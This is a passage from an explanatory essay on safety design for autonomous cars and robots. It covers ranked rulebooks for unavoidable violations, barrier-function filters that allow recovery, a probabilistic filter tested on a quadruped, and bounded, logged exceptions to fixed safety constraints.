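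Under this method, no problem is impossible to solve. If every outcome is terrible, the car can still choose the least terrible one because the rules measure degrees of violation. A rule that only said "no collisions" would be useless once a collision is unavoidable, so Censi and colleagues suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to people's bodies. The car then tries to avoid a collision and, if it can't, slows down as much as possible. Similarly, a speed-limit rule can measure how long the car exceeds the limit and by how much.

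One of their examples resembles the stalled car. An obstacle blocks the lane, and the car has four possible paths, from shortest to longest:

| Path | Gets blocked | Crosses the lane line | Too close to the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | No | Yes |
| b | No | No | Yes |
| c | No | Yes | No |
| d | No | Yes | No |

The top rule is to avoid getting blocked, and the bottom rule is to keep the path short. The order from best to worst is b, c, d, a if staying in the lane ranks above keeping clear of the obstacle, and c, d, b, a if it ranks below. Anyone can see which decision changed the car's behaviour and dispute it. When the rules form a single ranked list, the method gives the same order as minimum-violation planning, an established technique that chooses the path that breaks the least important rules by the least amount.

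A strict ranking of rules can still prevent recovery. Suppose the top rule is to minimise the chance that the car hits anybody by moving. Waiting always scores zero on this rule, so the car waits whether help takes five minutes or five hours, and the rule against blocking the lane never has any effect. Censi and colleagues allow engineers to combine rules of equal rank, for example by adding them. If the car adds the chance of hitting something to the chance of being hit, it gets the same answer as the formula p < r × T.

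Another of their examples ranks avoiding collisions that are the car's fault above avoiding collisions that somebody else causes. With this ranking, a car with a damaged sensor would probably stay in the lane, because a driver who ran into it from behind would usually be at fault. That might reduce the manufacturer's liability while increasing the total danger. Censi and colleagues say that national regulations based on public debate should ideally set the priorities between conflicting rules. This case is a good reason to agree, because a company shouldn't decide alone how much risk to pass to other drivers.

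### Filters that allow a way back

Some recent filters can bring a machine back after it has left its safe set. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes one that does this provided that the safe set meets a condition on how it withstands disturbances. The return is asymptotic, meaning that the machine keeps getting closer to the set but has no deadline for reaching it, which is a drawback when a robot is too close to a patient.

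*Exact-Time Safety Recovery using Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions with Optimal Barrier Tracking* lets a robot recover from a safety violation by changing the constraint over time. For example, a robot 0.3 metres from a patient might have to be at least 0.35 metres away after one second, 0.4 metres after two, and 0.5 metres after four. The controller follows these temporary limits while the robot is in violation, and a tester can check each one. Earlier methods guaranteed only an upper bound on the recovery time, and some could make the machine chatter near the edge of the safe set. The robot still needs enough room and power to keep to the schedule.

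On a real robot, a filter that tolerates some risk has worked better than one that ignores disturbances. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) tested a four-legged Unitree GO2 on a course 3 metres long and 1 metre wide. A sideways-sloping ramp with slippery plates pushed the robot towards the edge as it tried to walk at 1 m/s.

| Controller | Result |
|---|---|
| No safety filter | Consistently broke the constraint |
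| Filter that assumed no disturbance | Consistently broke the constraint |
| Filter that allowed for random disturbances | Succeeded in 4 of 5 runs |

The second filter would have guaranteed safety if its assumption had been true, but on the ramp it did no better by this measure than having no filter. The probabilistic filter guarantees only that the chance of a violation is limited, but it kept the robot safer in practice. With only five runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate is about 28 to 99 per cent. The researchers had also collected data from 5,000 steps on the same course, so the robot was prepared for this slope. A new kind of slippery floor would be a harder test.

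Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, certify only the recovery mode, as in the Simplex architecture. Engineers calculate a "tube" of states around a safe reference path, from which the recovery controller can return to the path. If it takes over at time τ while the machine is in the tube, the distance from the path at a later time t satisfies:

distance at t ≤ e^(−γ(t − τ)) × distance at τ

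The constant γ sets the speed of the return. At γ = 0.5 per second, the distance after four seconds is at most 14 per cent of its starting value. Distance here is a chosen measure that can include speed and direction as well as position.

This approach gives a rate of recovery, unlike the Simplex designs that only check whether the fallback can still take over. Its proof also allows for limited disturbances and model errors. Berrueta and colleagues report that it outperformed barrier filters in simulated drone flights among uncertain obstacles. It also repeatedly brought a full-size autonomous racing car back from an aggressive line at the limit of its grip in the rain.

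The racing result mainly solves the problem of too much caution. The whole tube lies inside the safe set, so the car can drive closer to the limit but is never allowed to break a constraint. If a collision threw the car out of the tube, the proof would no longer apply.

### Which constraints should give way?

Many safety constraints prevent harm indirectly. A half-metre gap makes contact unlikely, and a lane line keeps cars apart. When no action satisfies every constraint, the delivery schedule should give way first, then these indirect constraints, and last the limits on actual harm, such as the force on a patient's body.

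The exception needs its own limits. A hospital could allow its robot to come within half a metre of people only when the filter has no valid command, at 0.1 m/s or less, and for no more than ten seconds. The limit on contact force would still apply, and the robot would report each use of the exception to the hospital. Engineers can verify these conditions and inspectors can check them in a log, which preserves most of the advantages of a fixed rule. If the ten seconds run out, the robot stops and a person takes over with the brake release.

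The exception might allow a car in a live lane to creep to the shoulder only after a remote assistant or an independent sensor has confirmed that nobody is under the car or in its path. Without that confirmation, the car would have to wait, and its risk would grow until help arrived. The operator can reduce that risk by paying for more tow trucks.
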